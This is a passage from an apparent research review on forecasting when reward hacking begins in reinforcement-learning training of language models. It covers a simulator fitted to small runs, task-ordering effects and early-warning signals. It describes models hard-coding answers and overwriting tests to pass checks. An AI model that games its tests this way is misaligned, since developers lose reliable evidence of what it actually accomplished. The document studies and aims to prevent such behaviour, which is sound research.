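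ln(probability of hacking / probability of other) = starting value + offset

and, leaving out a term that smooths the changes, each step updates the offset by

new offset = old offset × (1 + ηa) + ηb

where η depends on the learning rate, and a and b depend on the sampled attempts. The term with a strengthens or weakens a change that training has already made, while b introduces new changes. Suppose that a puzzle starts with 1% hacks, 10% correct solutions and 89% other attempts. If its hacking offset rises to 3 and its other offset stays at zero, the shares become 17%, 8% and 75%.

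Both a and b allow a hack on one puzzle to make hacking on others more likely. With 992 puzzles, learning a separate effect for every pair would take millions of numbers. SimHack instead gives each puzzle one short list of numbers for its influence on other puzzles and another for its sensitivity to them. Deng and colleagues chose these numbers to make the predicted probabilities match the model's actual attempts as closely as possible at each step of the real runs.

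### How accurate the predictions were

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then predicted the median onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model. They had done ten real runs of each recipe but did not use them for fitting. For comparison, they also predicted the median onset of five of each recipe's real runs from the other five, and averaged the errors over 100 random splits.

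| Recipe for the 4-billion-parameter model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, different from the small runs | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, same as the small runs | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked puzzles first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked puzzles last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest puzzles first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 attempts per puzzle | 19.3% | 40.3% |
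| 64 attempts per puzzle | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes from earliest to latest onset more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67 for the real runs. This is the strongest evidence that small runs are informative, because runs of a small model, combined with samples from the untrained larger one, predicted hacking in the larger model better than five training runs of the larger model did.

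The real runs did badly largely because onset varies so much from one run to the next, so a developer who trains a single copy and sees when it starts to hack has a poor estimate of when the next copy will. The test also limits how well any prediction can do. When ten runs are split into two groups of five, the average of all ten lies midway between the two group averages. A prediction equal to the average of all ten would therefore have half the error of using one group to predict the other, or about 12%. This holds exactly for averages and only roughly for medians, but it suggests that SimHack's 11.3% is close to the lowest error possible on this test.

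The two zeros in the table probably reflect how Deng and colleagues score runs that never reach the 50% threshold, rather than the accuracy of either method. They record the last step of such a run as its onset, so if most runs with the lower learning rate never reached the threshold, any method that predicted no onset would have zero error. Without the lower-learning-rate recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%, so the comparison hardly changes.

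For someone deciding how long a run can safely last, an early onset of hacking matters more than a typical one. Deng and colleagues therefore also predicted the step by which a fifth of the runs would have started hacking, and they penalized late predictions four times as heavily as early ones. SimHack's advantage nearly disappeared on this score. Its average penalty was 0.079, against 0.083 for the real runs, and it did worse on three of the eight recipes.

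The ten small runs took about 133 GPU hours, less than three runs of the larger model at 49 GPU hours each. Five real runs of all eight recipes would take about 1,960. The 133 hours do not include measuring the larger model's starting behavior, which took about a million attempts, roughly as many as in twenty of its training runs. But that sampling involves no weight updates, and researchers can reuse it for every recipe with the same starting model, so SimHack saves the most compute when there are many recipes to compare.

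### Starting rates, task order and attempts per task

In Deng and colleagues' runs, a higher initial hack rate did not reliably mean an earlier onset. Some models that often hacked before training took much longer to reach 50% than others that hardly hacked. More common words did take over sooner in Prime Intellect's experiment, but it changed only the rewarded word and kept the model, task and settings the same. Starting rates can predict the order of onsets under those conditions and still be a poor guide when the recipes differ.

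Prime Intellect's runs with the secretly rewarded word "silver" support this explanation. The prompts were identical, so the word should have been about equally common at the start, but how soon it took over depended on how the company graded the visible task. It took over after 47 steps when the visible task was so easy that the model already got full marks, and after 58 steps when the model could gradually improve. Tasks that are too easy can therefore speed up hacking, as can tasks that are too hard, because in both cases honest work earns little additional reward.

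Deng and colleagues compared four standard task orders with four that they designed by hand and selected using SimHack's predictions. In real training, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average with the selected orders. The models' rate of honest solutions before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. Across all eight orders, the predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

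Putting the easiest puzzles first, a common choice in reinforcement learning, led to an earlier onset of hacking than many alternatives did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard puzzles for later, when there are few honest solutions to compete with a newly discovered exploit. If so, a shortened run that stops partway through an easy-first schedule is especially misleading, because it contains the puzzles on which hacking is least likely to spread. A shortened run that mixes easy and hard puzzles in the same proportions as the full-length run avoids this problem, but presents them in a different order.

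Using 32 or 64 attempts per puzzle could also make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues kept the number of puzzles per step at 16, so the total batch grew with the number of attempts, and their result can't separate the effects of the two. Khatri and colleagues varied the attempts per problem from 8 to 32 while keeping the total batch fixed, and the task performance curves barely changed. Nobody seems to have run the same test for hacking, so cutting the number of attempts to save compute may also delay the start of hacking.

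SimHack can also estimate which puzzles do the most to spread hacking, which aren't necessarily the ones on which the model hacks most. In one of the highest-ranked examples, the model was asked to count the ways to color a grid, and it wrote code that returned fixed answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. In that environment, most of the early code that passed only the examples was just incorrect. Clear hard-coding was much rarer at first but eventually dominated training, so counting the most frequent early failures would have drawn attention to the wrong behavior.

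### What the simulator needs to know

SimHack depends on knowing the exploit in advance. Each environment that Deng and colleagues used had one planted loophole and a program to detect its use. The simulator can predict how hacking spreads only if someone can label hacks in the small runs and in the larger model's first attempts. An exploit the detector misses would count as a correct solution or an ordinary failure.

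Very rare exploits cause a similar difficulty. When the larger model never hacks a puzzle in 1,024 attempts, the simulator assigns a small positive probability instead of zero, so the prediction depends partly on an arbitrary number. EleutherAI's experiments showed that such low rates are hard to measure properly. If the small runs contain no hacking at all, they provide no data on how it spreads.

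The small and large runs also have to share a pool of tasks, because SimHack's lists of numbers belong to particular puzzles. It cannot predict what happens when a developer adds a new puzzle, let alone a new kind of environment with its own exploits. The earlier calculation about leaving out every exploitable environment therefore applies in full to SimHack.

Finally, Deng and colleagues tested predictions across model sizes much more than across lengths of training. In the run_tests() environment, runs of the smaller model averaged 239 steps and runs of the larger one 193. SimHack predicted what a larger model would do over roughly the same number of steps, but it has not yet been shown to predict what happens at step 5,000 from 200 steps. The larger model was also tiny by current standards. The increase from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters is small compared with the increase from 4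 billion to the hundreds of billions in a developer's model.

### Warning signs once a run has started

Researchers can also start the long run and watch for signs of trouble. Beigi and colleagues' combined measure of how often a model can explain an exploit when asked passed its threshold about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away when the measure was at 0.15, about 40 at 0.35 and about 20 at 0.55.

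The measure also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate could, since a model that seldom hacks can be closer to widespread hacking than one that hacks fairly often. Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset of hacking by both quantities. Twenty steps later, the hack rate was 37% among checkpoints that had hacked less than 5% of the time but scored high on the measure, and 25% among those that had hacked 15% to 30% of the time but scored low.

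These numbers may not apply to other models. Under the same training, an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters ended with a higher score than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.82 against 0.78) but hacked less (48% against 65%). Beigi and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.35 to describe their results, though they say that nearby thresholds give the same order of events. The warning was shorter when a model already knew how to hack. After they closed two of three loopholes, the model's ability to explain the remaining one rose only 12 to 17 steps before its use of that loophole did.

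Other signals give less notice or measure something slightly different.

| Signal | When it appears |
|---|---|
| Ability to explain exploits when asked (Beigi and colleagues) | About 40 steps before a sustained hack rate of 25% |
| Patterns in the gradients of individual answers (*Gradient Fingerprints*) | From the earliest checkpoints, in a run where hacking dominates by step 20 |
| Reliance on seeing the rubric (Mahmoud and colleagues) | At the peak of the panel's score for two models, and 75 steps before it for a third |
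| Variation in the hidden reward within a group (Prime Intellect) | Within two steps of hacking taking off |

The second signal is how each answer would change the model's weights. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) used it to detect hacks on mathematics problems before they were obvious in the text. Two methods that rely on the model's output scored at most 53% and 43% early on, where 100% means no missed hacks and no false alarms. The gradient method finds hacks that have already happened, which can help stop them from spreading, but it does not forecast them.

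The signal from Mahmoud and colleagues is meant to show when to stop training. In their medical runs with a weak judge, it peaked at the same step as the panel's score for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, at steps 250 and 200 respectively. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it peaked at step 325, 75 steps before the panel's score did. In practice the warning would come later than these steps, because a researcher can't recognize a peak until the signal has been falling for a while.

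Prime Intellect's signal gives almost no warning because it peaks at nearly the same time as takeoff. A word that appears in a share h of the texts has a variance of h(1 − h), which is largest when h is one half, and the company defined takeoff as the point where h stays above one half.

A warning 40 steps ahead leaves time to pause a run, save a checkpoint and inspect the tests, but it is too short to predict step 5,000 from step 200. A low reading at the end of a shortened run suggests only that a known kind of hacking is unlikely in the next few dozen steps, while a high reading is a good reason to extend the run.

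### Spending a fixed budget

Researchers usually have a fixed amount of compute and must decide what to cut. The average GPU hours used by Deng and colleagues' runs in the run_tests() environment show what researchers could run with 1,000 hours on A100s. These averages are approximate because some runs used larger batches than others.

| Model | Length of a single run | Number of 200-step runs instead | Times through the puzzles in the single run |
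|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 17,900 steps | 90 | 289 |
| 4 billion parameters | 3,900 steps | 20 | 63 |

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, studied how the division of a compute budget affects task performance, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. For the same compute, a larger model gets fewer rollouts and fewer updates. They found that the best division depended on the model, the reward and the test used to evaluate the result. A language-model judge also uses part of the budget. In their 3-billion-parameter runs, training reward was highest when about 72% of the compute went to updates if simple rules did the scoring, but only about 45% if a reward model did. Using a better judge in a shortened run may therefore leave fewer steps in which hacking could appear.

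They also tested whether small pilot runs could guide the choice of recipe. The pilots always correctly showed whether a setting needed many updates or fewer, but using them to choose a recipe did not improve the results in new runs.

Training a small model for a long time is the best way to look for exploits that take thousands of updates to become common. The main risk is that the model is too weak to use them, as Beigi and colleagues' smallest model seemed to be, and more steps might not make up for that. The minimum size depends on the exploit, since Deng and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter model learned to overwrite its tests. Above that minimum, size may matter less. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak judge, the share of undeserved credit rose by about 25 percentage points at each size tested (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters).

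A long run also needs enough tasks. After 289 passes through the same 992 puzzles, the small model might have memorized many of the solutions and have little left to learn from them. More steps on the same puzzles would be a poor stand-in for a developer's run, which keeps adding new tasks.

Training a large model briefly shows what a capable model tries early in training, including exploits that a small one could not carry out. On task performance, the larger Llama 4 Scout passed the final result of Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best model size increased with total compute. Its fitted formula can predict the performance of an untried recipe, though the paper limits such predictions to the range of compute it observed.

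However, a short run of a large model misses any hacking that appears late, and a more capable model may solve the early tasks honestly, which would delay hacking further. Asking the model directly about exploits can partly make up for this. Running several copies can also help, because hacking starts at very different points in different runs, but even twenty runs of 200 steps provide no direct evidence about what happens after step 200.

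Researchers can study late behavior in a short run by starting from a late checkpoint of a full-length one. Beigi and colleagues found that a model that has hacked before can quickly return to hacking, so a researcher could take one late checkpoint and try many changes to the rewards or tests, each for a few dozen steps. This requires that someone has already done the long run and is willing to share the checkpoint.

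A short run's results also depend on the checkpoint's earlier training. Khalifa and colleagues showed that a small share of cheating examples in earlier training can lead to widespread cheating later, so a hack that appears within 20 steps may come more from that training than from the tasks being tested. Such a run cannot show when the tendency arose or whether a different training recipe would have prevented it.

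Earlier training can also narrow the range of methods a model tries. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers per question from their model before and after 200 steps of mathematics training. The average number of different methods fell from 3.24 to 2.66, although about 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the original model's 16. On one mathematics competition, training raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 16% to 33% but lowered the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 90% to 83%. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, the trained model did better on both measures. If exploits behave like other methods, a late checkpoint may use some of them often and rarely try others that the starting model would have found.
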